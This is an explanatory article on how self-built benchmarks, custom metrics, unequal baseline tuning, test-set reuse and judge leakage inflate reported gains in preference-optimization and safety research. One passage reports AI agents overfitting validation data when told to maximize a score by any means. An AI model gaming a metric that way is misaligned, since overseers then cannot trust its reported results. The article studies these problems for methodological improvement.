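# Self-built benchmarks and custom metrics in alignment research: how they distort claims of progress, and what helps

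## What does it take to show that an alignment method works?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to, for instance by giving honest, helpful and harmless answers. Much of this work consists of developing new ways to train language models. Researchers train some models with a new method and compare them with models they trained in an older way. They usually do this on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule, called the metric, for scoring a model's answers. The baseline is the older method or untreated model that the new method has to beat. The researchers normally choose the benchmark, metric and baseline themselves. Sometimes they also build the benchmark (a self-built benchmark) or devise or alter a metric for one paper (a custom metric), and then nobody can compare their numbers with those in other papers.

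A typical case comes from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), holds a coefficient called β constant throughout training. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) introduced a version that keeps adjusting β. They trained two open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with their method, DPO and nine other methods, and scored the results on public tests of chat answers. On the main test, AlpacaEval 2, the Llama model scored 19.2 with DPO and 22.7 with the new method, and the Qwen model scored 17.2 and 22.1.

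These scores are win rates. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval as a set of 805 instructions of the kind people type to a chatbot. The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. An LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so a model matched against itself gets 50%. Because LLM judges tend to favour long answers, among other biases, Dubois and colleagues added a correction. They use a regression to estimate how much the difference in length contributed to the verdicts, then calculate the win rate with that difference set to zero. The scores of 19.2 and 22.7 include this correction, and the gain of 3.5 points corresponds to roughly 28 more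 wins in 805.

### How preference optimization works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes the older, three-step method for training a model to follow human preferences. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. After SFT, the model answers questions instead of continuing them with more web text, as it tended to do before.

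Next, one or more models write two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one, which produces a preference pair. The rater can be a person, but in UltraFeedback, the dataset that Qu and colleagues used for their main experiment, it was another language model. Researchers then use these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

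In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty, weighted by β, keeps the language model close to the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, and solving it backwards expresses the reward in terms of the language model itself:

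$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the formula for the rater's preference gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training pushes down. It is easiest to write with $s(y)$, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$:

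$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

For a single pair the loss is then:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The coefficient β controls how close training keeps the model to the reference model.

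Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −48, so the rejected answer is slightly more likely. Training starts from an identical copy, so both values of $s$ are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Some steps later, the model gives the preferred answer −46 and the rejected answer −54. The preferred answer has gained 4 and the rejected answer has lost 6, a margin of 10. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.313. With β at 0.01, it is −log σ(0.1), or 0.644, so most of the possible reduction in loss on this pair remains.

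A pair's influence on further training is proportional to σ(−β × margin), which starts at 0.5. At a margin of 10, this factor is still 0.475 if β is 0.01, but 0.269 if β is 0.1 and about 0.0003 if β is 0.8. A large β therefore makes learning fade after a small move away from the reference model. Qu and colleagues call this factor the learning signal, and their method adjusts β to keep β times the margin near a target. With a target of 0.4, a margin of 10 would move β towards 0.04.

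### The choices behind a gain of 3.5 points

The baseline matters most in this case. On the Llama model, DPO scores 19.2 with β set to 0.01, 8.7 at 0.1, and 6.6 at 0.8, which is slightly below the SFT model's 6.8. Qu and colleagues fairly compared their method with DPO at the best of the five β values they report. If they had used 0.1 for the baseline and left their own result unchanged, the gain would have been 14 points.

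A second choice is the tuning budget, the number of training settings that researchers try for a method before they report its best result. The new method has a setting that DPO lacks, the target just described. Qu and colleagues show AlpacaEval 2 results for eight targets on each model, and on the Llama model these range from 4.3 to 22.7. The headline score for each model is the highest of the eight. They report that they had already narrowed the target to between 0.35 and 0.45 on separate development data, so they were not choosing freely among all eight test results. Within that range, the gain over DPO is still 1.7, 3.5 or 1.9 points on the Llama model and 4.9, 1.7 or 1.4 on the Qwen model, depending on the target. All six gains are positive, but the largest is more than three times the smallest. *AdaDPO* (2026), which proposes another variant, compares methods more evenly by reporting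 each one's best result from the same 16 combinations of learning rate and β.

A measured gain can also be due to chance. Qu and colleagues give standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points for their AlpacaEval 2 scores. If the errors of two such scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.6, so a gain of 3.5 would be a little above two standard errors and a gain of 1.4 would be below one. These standard errors reflect the limited number of test prompts but leave out the effect of the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. A different seed produces a different model, and Lambert advises running several because the effect can be meaningful. Scores also vary when the same finished model is evaluated repeatedly. In the Olmo 3 project, which Lambert cites, the standard deviation between such runs averaged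 1.24 points on AlpacaEval. Some published gains are smaller than that. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a new state of the art with a win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.60% for DPO, though its lead on a second test, Arena-Hard, is 3.7 points.

The scoring rule can also change the size of a gain even when the answers stay the same. On the Qwen model, the new method leads DPO by 4.9 points with the length correction and by 3.0 without it.

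Finally, the direction of an effect, and not only its size, can depend on the test and its judge. Earlier papers in this line used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding technical queries, but Qu and colleagues left it out of their main evaluation because OpenAI had retired the model that served as its judge. In an appendix, they used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead and re-scored the models that Meng, Xia and Chen had released with *SimPO* (2024), an earlier alternative to DPO. The SFT model scored 26.4, SimPO 20.1 and DPO 16.3, and all the other preference optimization methods they re-scored also fell below the SFT model they had started from. Qu and colleagues reasonably conclude that results under the new judge may not be comparable with the old ones. *AdaDPO* contains a milder example, in which its method leads on AlpacaEval 2 but trails DPO on Arena-Hard by 41.5% to 42.9%, with overlapping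 confidence intervals.

### Four degrees of separation between developer and test

Outsiders can make some of these choices instead of the developers. In an independent evaluation, people who did not propose the method design or run the test. A held-out test uses items that the developers could not see or tune against. In practice, tests vary in how separate they are from the developers.

| Arrangement | Who picks the items | Who sets the scoring and other conditions | Can developers see the items? |
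|---|---|---|---|
| Own test and own scoring | Developers | Developers | Yes |
| Public test with own settings | Outsiders | Partly developers | Yes |
| Public test with fixed settings | Outsiders | Outsiders | Yes |
| Hidden test run by others | Outsiders | Outsiders | No |

The original DPO experiments are near the top of the table. Rafailov and colleagues took Reddit posts from an existing dataset, but they set up the comparison and wrote the judge's instructions themselves. They compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used in the older approach. When they asked GPT-4 only which summary better covered the important points, DPO won 47% of the time. When the instructions also mentioned conciseness, it won 54%, which put it ahead of PPO. Human raters preferred DPO in 58% of cases, and Rafailov and colleagues used the second wording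 for their main results because it generally came closer to human judgment. They published both figures, but without the human ratings a reader would have had no way to choose between them.

Adjusting a public test can be sensible, but it can also make the scores impossible to compare with those from other papers. *SLIME* (2026) uses Arena-Hard but replaces the default opponent, OpenAI's o3-mini, with answers from the small model Gemma3-4B-it, because o3-mini was too strong for models of four billion parameters. The resulting scores give some information about the methods in that paper, but they can't be compared with other Arena-Hard scores. *RainbowPO* (2024) adjusts AlpacaEval less visibly, keeping the standard judge template but choosing its own settings for how randomly the models pick their words.

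Meng and colleagues followed each public test's own protocol and reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Fixed settings prevent a developer from picking a convenient opponent or judge, but the developer can still run the test many times and keep the training settings that score best.

The same paper also reports a result from a test that others ran. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own questions, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so no developer can see the questions in advance. Meng and colleagues built their strongest model on Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 72.4%, far above the 55.0% of a GPT-4 Turbo version on the same leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, it moved from 36th place to 25th, the best position of any model under ten billion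 parameters. Both results show an improvement, but few readers would have guessed 25th place from the AlpacaEval result. Dubois and colleagues also note that live votes are too expensive for everyday development.

### Why alignment has no answer key

Arithmetic is easy to score because a short program can check that 17 times 24 is 408, and it makes little difference who wrote the program. Dubois and colleagues call evaluation "straightforward to implement and trust" when questions have a fixed set of answers. Lambert presents two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. That question has no factual answer, so scoring it depends on somebody's preference.

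Rafailov and colleagues ran experiments both with and without a known reward function. In one, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier defined what counted as positive, so they could compute the true reward exactly. For summaries and dialogue they had no such function and used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for human ones. Even human judges agreed with each other only 65% of the time when comparing summaries from DPO and PPO.

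Honesty and harmlessness are even harder to measure. A model may answer a question about an investment with only true statements but leave out the one fact that would have changed the user's mind. Evaluators will disagree about whether that answer is honest, so whoever writes the scoring rule has to decide. In alignment research, that is often the person whose method is being tested.

The 3.5 points in the opening example therefore combine the effect of a new training rule with the effect of the choices Qu and colleagues had to make to measure it. None of this was dishonest, and their own paper includes the figures needed to break down the result. One way to separate the two effects is to let others repeat the test, or to tune every method equally, and see how much the gain shrinks. This shrinkage can be large for preference optimization. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms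 are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained DPO and a range of its rivals with the same procedure and found that, after tuning, the rivals did about as well as DPO or worse.

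## How can honest researchers overstate their own results?

Researchers can report every number correctly and still publish a gain that is too large. They make dozens of decisions between having an idea and publishing a table of results, many of them after seeing some scores. A lead that disappears under equal tuning therefore does not mean that anyone cheated. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, are convinced that very few researchers intend to cheat, but they think every researcher is at risk because a preference for one outcome can influence decisions unnoticed.

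*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) identifies three kinds of practice that distort results but fall short of fraud. Contamination means that information from the test leaks into the model's development. Cherrypicking means choosing the tests, runs or comparisons that favour one's own method. Misreporting means describing results in a misleading way.

Contamination, cherrypicking and misreporting can each be deliberate or innocent. A developer who trains a model on the test answers usually knows it, but test questions can also slip into training data with text from the web. Seven other practices require no intent to mislead. Reusing a test many times and judging a model with the same LLM that labelled its training data are forms of contamination. Choosing tests late, tuning methods unequally and building a test around one's own method are forms of cherrypicking.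 Omitting tests and making overly broad claims are forms of misreporting.

### Choosing among tests after seeing the scores

Suppose a team compares a new method with DPO on ten benchmarks, and the new method is actually no better. At the 5% significance level, each benchmark has a 5% probability of showing a significant difference through chance alone. If the ten results are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the test covers differences in both directions, each benchmark has only a 2.5% probability of falsely favouring the new method, and the probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Results on real benchmarks tend to be correlated, which usually lowers these figures.

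The team may then write its paper around the benchmark that worked and sincerely explain why that one matters most. Psychologists call this HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, point out that machine learning researchers do the same when they test various ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising.

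*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of time series datasets, includes a deliberately silly example. The "new method" deletes the first quarter of every series and then applies the standard distance measure to the rest. It beat the baseline on all twenty hand-picked datasets, but results on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. An outsider who sees only the twenty results has almost no way to know whether the researchers chose those datasets before or after computing the scores.

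Nießl and colleagues measured how far reasonable choices can change a ranking. They took a finished comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients and varied four choices: the selection of datasets (nine options), the measure of accuracy (two), the way to fill in missing results (four) and the way to combine the datasets into one ranking (four). Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of the 288 resulting rankings, and even a method that uses no information about individual patients reached third place. The rankings were not arbitrary, since one method that relies on clinical data alone came first or second in about half of them.

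Nießl and colleagues also changed one decision at a time, keeping whichever option most helped a given method, because no honest researcher would try all 288 combinations to find a favourable one. Eleven of the 13 methods ended up at their best possible rank or one place below it, and eleven needed no more than two changes. A researcher could easily make two such changes and have a good reason for each.

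### Tuning one's own method more than the baseline

Researchers who have spent months on a new loss function know which settings suit it, but they may have run the baseline only once, with settings from an older paper. In *LSC-DPO*, a careless choice of β could have lowered the DPO baseline's score by more than ten points. Better settings produce a real gain that will usually reappear on new prompts, so testing on them can't show that the older method would have improved just as much with the same tuning.

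The problem is common outside alignment research. In *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), Brigato, Barz and colleagues studied image classification with small training sets. They concluded that researchers usually tune the method they propose but train baselines with default settings that suit large datasets. Their tuned baseline beat the published baselines by large margins. *FairPrep* (2019) describes a similar imbalance in a study that tuned methods for making algorithms fairer but not the algorithms themselves.

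*Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021) concludes that proper tuning can bring as much improvement as a new modelling technique. It retested a recommendation algorithm that was over a decade old and had done poorly as a baseline on four well-known benchmarks. After careful manual tuning, the algorithm was competitive.

Honest researchers can overstate their results by unknowingly setting up the baseline less well than their own method. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) describes adjustments that experts make without thinking to mention them, such as shuffling the training data or stopping training early. Outsiders may not know that these matter, and an automated search over learning rates won't find them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a researcher who picks a family of learning rate schedules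 because it works well with the new technique, without knowing whether it suits the baseline.

### How luck favours the best of several runs

Unequal tuning inflates a gain even when the extra settings make no real difference, because the method with more attempts has more chances of a lucky score. Researchers can calculate the size of this effect for a test like AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts.

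Assume that each prompt ends in a win or a loss, that the prompts are independent and that the true win rate is 50%. The standard error of the measured win rate is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} = 0.0176,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. Qu and colleagues' standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points are smaller, partly because their win rates are far below 50% and partly because their judge gives probabilities instead of simple verdicts.

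Suppose researchers try ten settings of a new method, all exactly as good as the baseline, and report the highest score. They run the baseline once. The baseline's error is zero on average, but the highest of several random errors is usually positive. If the ten errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 1.76 points, the expected false gain is 1.54 × 1.76, or 2.7 points.

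The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because all ten models answer the same prompts. If the prompts happen to suit one version of the method, they will tend to suit the others too. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two versions. A share ρ of the variance is then common to all of them and raises or lowers their scores together, so picking the highest score exploits only the remaining share, 1 − ρ. Writing $m_k$ for the average highest value of $k$ independent standard normal errors, the expected false gain is

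$$\text{false gain} = \text{SE} \times m_k \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With ten settings and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.76 × 1.54 × 0.71, or 1.9 points.

| Settings tried | Average highest error, in standard errors | False gain if ρ = 0 | False gain if ρ = 0.5 | False gain if ρ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

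The last column uses a correlation from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026). Yang and Chen trained ten DPO variants of one Qwen model and scored them on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The median correlation between the variants' combined scores was 0.81, compared with 0.42 to 0.58 for models trained with SFT. DPO changes a model relatively little, so its variants stay similar and picking the best one benefits less from luck. Win rates from an LLM judge may correlate differently.

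The assumption that all settings are equally good also matters. Yang and Chen prove that, when no variant is truly better than the competitor, a large false lead is most likely if every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. Variants that are clearly worse seldom win by luck. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu and colleagues reported the best of eight targets for their method and the best of five β values for DPO. If the errors were independent and the settings equally good, the highest of eight errors would average 1.42 standard errors and the highest of five would average 1.16. With a standard error of 1.2 points, even then the extra attempts would add only (1.42 − 1.16) × 1.2, or 0.3 points, so this kind of luck explains little of their 3.5-point gain.

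Many published leads are too small for selection to be the main worry. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even before any correction for hidden attempts.

### Using one test set again and again

Developers usually look at a score, change the loss function, test again and continue in whichever direction worked, rather than choosing from a list of settings fixed in advance. After many rounds, the method may work better on the benchmark's 805 prompts than on prompts in general.

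Statistical theory allows for considerable damage. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the process of development could end in any of $M$ models and the test has $n$ independent items. With probability 1 − δ, the test scores of all these models are then within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

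of their true values. For 805 prompts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.1 points if $M$ is ten and 10.4 points if $M$ is a million. $M$ has to include every model that any sequence of test scores could have led to, and this number grows quickly when each attempt depends on earlier scores.

In practice, public tests have usually been more reliable than this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined over one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could check their progress repeatedly on one test set, but a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set. When researchers built new versions of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scores fell but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

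Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the effect of tuning on the test set by training 36,000 models on five image and text classification tasks. In each run they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and picked the best one twice, once using a separate validation set and once using the test set. Picking on the test set raised test accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a smaller test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both procedures picked the same setting. When they tuned all models on the test set, the top-ranked model stayed the same on all five tasks.

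One explanation, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful machine learning strategies are short. They had an AI agent develop models on eight datasets while receiving validation scores. A second agent condensed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third, which had never seen a validation score, tried to reproduce the result from that prompt. The third agent largely succeeded, even with 32 tokens. A prompt that short has room for an architecture and a learning rate, but little for the peculiarities of thousands of test items.

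The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score, whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Human developers who mainly care about one leaderboard are somewhere between these two conditions.

These findings are good evidence against the worst fears about reused tests, but they do not cover every kind of reuse. Fregonara and colleagues searched at random, so no attempt built on an earlier score, and they note that their experiments leave out the combined effect of many research groups using one test for years. Their result about rankings also depends on tuning every model the same way. On MRPC, the model DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when the researchers tuned both on the validation set. Tuning on the test set raised RoBERTa's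 score to 87.1%, so RoBERTa would have ranked first if it alone had been tuned that way.

None of the three studies used an LLM judge, and all of them used tests with enough items and clear scoring rules. They also don't cover weak baselines, unpublished results, or tests that developers built for their own method.

### Building test items around the weakness that the method fixes

Researchers who train a chatbot to stop agreeing with users who state a false belief will naturally write a test with many false beliefs in it. Suppose half of the test items contain one, the baseline model fails on all of these, and the new model fails on only half of them. If the models do equally well on the other items, the new model scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 points, higher. If only 2% of real conversations contain such a belief, the same improvement in ordinary use is 0.02 × 0.5, or one point.

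Both figures are correct, and it makes sense for a test to concentrate on the problem under study. But the 25 points overstate the result when readers take them to measure how much more honest the model is overall. If the same people write the training examples and the test items, they may also begin most false beliefs with a phrase like "I'm pretty sure that", and the model may learn to react to the phrase instead of the error.

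A similar bias can arise from ordinary tasks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes a researcher who picks tasks on which a model easily memorizes its training data, but does too little to keep the baseline from memorizing it. A new method that happens to limit memorization will then look better for reasons largely unrelated to its main idea.

### Scoring with the model that labelled the training data

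In preference optimization, researchers often use language models both to label the training pairs and to judge the finished model. If the same model does both, the finished model may learn the labeler's particular preferences, and the judge will then reward them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in *Preference Leakage*.

Researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then used both of those models as judges. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate from the related judge, the one that wrote its training answers, exceeds its average win rate from both judges. If the related judge gives it 60% and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The mean score for the two copies was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers.

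With DPO, where GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers, the score was 5.2%. When the average win rate is near 50%, this is a 2.6-point advantage for the related model, about as large as many published gains. However, the pairing of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed practically no effect after SFT.

The judges did not seem to recognize their own student models' answers, since they did about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers. However, a small classifier could tell which of three trained models had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the training data had left traces in the answers. When a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

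Researchers can easily train and evaluate a model with ratings from closely related AI models by accident. GPT-4 rated the answers in the original UltraFeedback dataset, and its successor GPT-4 Turbo is the usual judge on AlpacaEval 2. The resulting bias probably cancels in part when researchers compare DPO with a variant trained on the same labels, because both models learn from the same rater. It doesn't cancel when they compare DPO with the SFT model, which wasn't trained on those labels.

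### Leaving out failed tests and claiming too much

A team may drop a test because its judge seems unreliable, its scores are noisy or the paper is too long. These can all be good reasons, but researchers tend to look harder for them when a result is disappointing. Suppose a new method is no better than its baseline. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.76 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.76 × √2, or about 2.5 points. About half of the tests will then show a gain by chance, and these gains will average 0.8 × 2.5, or 2 points. A paper that reports only those tests will overstate the method's effect by an average of 2 points.

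Qu and colleagues at least reported their Arena-Hard results in an appendix, but many omissions leave no trace. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). They suggest a similar survey for machine learning, where the rates could be quite different.

Researchers can also report every test and still claim too much in the paper's abstract. A standard error on AlpacaEval shows how much the score might change with other prompts of the same kind. It does not show whether the model would be more honest, refuse dangerous requests or do better on difficult technical questions, and adding more chat prompts would not change that. Even two tests of general helpfulness can disagree, as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard did about *AdaDPO*. A sentence such as "our method improves alignment"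 claims far more than either test measures.

Even careful work on evaluation can overstate its results. Fregonara and colleagues write that their evidence helps to "normalize" tuning on the test set, but their experiments cover only random searches, mostly of 30 settings, on classification tasks, as they note in their limitations section.

### Why the incentives point the same way

Researchers have to publish, and reviewers look for something new that beats what came before. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), machine learning researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it outperforms the best existing result on a relevant benchmark. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) says researchers have sometimes dismissed algorithms over fractions of a percentage point. Differences that small are often within the range of chance,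 so this standard partly rewards luck. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a critique of medical imaging research that attributes some of the field's biases to the desire to publish and the quest for novelty.

Selection also affects which papers get written and published. Suppose 20 teams each invent a variant of DPO with no real advantage, and each runs one fair, independent test. The chance that at least one team finds a significant lead in its own favour is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A team that finds one has the strongest reason to write a paper, and reviewers are more likely to accept that paper. Nobody has done anything wrong, but a reader who sees only the published result will overestimate the method.

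Fair comparisons also take a lot of computing time. Qu and colleagues compared eleven methods on two models, which takes at least 22 training runs. Trying the 16 combinations of settings from *AdaDPO* for every method would take 352 runs, and running each combination with three seeds would take 1,056. Most of that computing time would go to improving other people's methods, which would tend to make the new one look less impressive. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* observes that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to produce the most impressive results.

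Researchers who check a published gain are rewarded less than those who propose a new method. A researcher who spends months tuning DPO and finds that it matches a newer method has no new method to present. Bell and Kampman propose that conferences add a replication track and an award for reproducible work alongside the best paper award. They also report that small rewards can change what researchers do. After one psychology journal began awarding badges for good practice, the share of its papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%.

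## Why does alignment research have so many benchmarks, and is that bad?

Alignment researchers have often built their own benchmarks when they couldn't find a suitable test for their method. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, ranging from tests of how often a model refuses harmful requests to tests of whether an auditor can find a hidden flaw in a model. It classes only seven as popular, meaning they are a community standard or have many citations. Benchmarks do harm when only one team uses them, because nobody can compare the results with anything else. Having many benchmarks is not harmful in itself, and it can even make researchers harder to fool.

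### Many benchmarks, few shared ones

The number of benchmarks grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Only nine came out before 2021, compared with 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. About half of the 144 were written by hand, mostly by the people who published them. The supply of new test material grew more slowly than the totals suggest, though, because 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older ones.

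Companies used few of these datasets when they released models. Röttger and colleagues read the publications that accompanied the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. These models came from 29 releases, 16 of which reported safety results. Those 16 releases used only 14 open safety datasets between them, and six of the datasets appeared in a single release. Eleven of the 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed data, and three of those used only undisclosed data, so outsiders could not repeat those tests.

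AI benchmarks in general show a similar pattern. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most common one, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of all the announcements. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks that they used on their own models. None of the 231 addresses safety. Developers usually put safety results in separate documents called model cards, which Baack and colleagues left out, so their figures are only indirect evidence about alignment.

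Alignment researchers may simply have inherited this habit from machine learning. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 benchmarks in image and language processing. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time.

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who were often unsure whether anyone had adopted their work. For their own safety evaluations, those in industry relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) rather than published benchmarks. One of the five suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations. Five interviews can't show how common these views are, but they are consistent with the low rates of benchmark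 reuse.

### What the benchmarks cover

Having many benchmarks could still be useful if each tested something different. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks from papers with the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "alignment" or "bias" in the title or abstract. Yu and colleagues read the papers in batches and recorded how each benchmark worked, and a second author checked every entry. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks and stopped at 210, so the review is only a sample, and they describe their counts as indicative.

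| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Score safety mainly or only as a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Grade the severity of harm | 36 | 17% |
| Grade severity and give a principled reason for the grades | 14 | 7% |

A typical benchmark in the first row uses a fixed list of toxic or manipulative prompts. Another 33 benchmarks are designed to find new variants of a familiar problem, and only two are designed to find problems nobody anticipated. A new safety benchmark is therefore more likely to cover something researchers already test than to explore unknown problems.

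Pass-or-fail rates also hide differences in how much a failure matters. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 81% of test requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real chats, however, sexual content made up 5.9% of requests and violence or extremism 0.8%. Multiplying each share by the rate of failed refusals puts failures on sexual content at about 1.2% of all requests and failures on violence or extremism at 0.12%, a tenfold difference. The chats are not a representative sample, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful, and it reflects only how often failures happen, not how severe they are. Of the 36 benchmarks that do grade severity, 22 base their grades on the developers' own judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason for them.

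### One set of answers, three scoring rules

Sharing a dataset does not guarantee comparable results, because researchers can score the same answers in different ways. Solanke found that familiar metric names often refer to different measurements. Some refusal metrics reward a model for refusing harmful requests, others for not refusing safe ones, and another for abstaining when uncertain. Solanke did not count how often this happens across the catalogue.

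In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 100 harmful requests and are measured on the same property.

| Type of answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" | 70 | 40 |
| Steers the user towards something safe, without a stock phrase | 10 | 45 |
| Uses a stock phrase, then gives some harmful detail anyway | 20 | 0 |
| Complies in full | 0 | 15 |

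One common rule counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase. By that rule, model A has a refusal rate of 90% and model B 40%, so A is safer. Under another rule, an LLM judge checks whether the answer contains anything harmful. By that standard, A fails on 20% of requests and B on 15%, so B is safer. Under a severity rule, the judge gives harmless answers 1, partial help 3 and full compliance 5. Model A averages (80 × 1 + 20 × 3) / 100, or 1.4, and model B averages (85 × 1 + 15 × 5) / 100, or 1.6, which puts A ahead again. If partial help scored 4, the models would tie at 1.6.

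The developer of either model could choose a scoring rule that favours it and defend the choice. Checking for stock phrases is quick and gives the same result every time. A pass-or-fail judge catches harmful answers that begin with an apology, and a severity scale distinguishes a vague hint from a full set of instructions.

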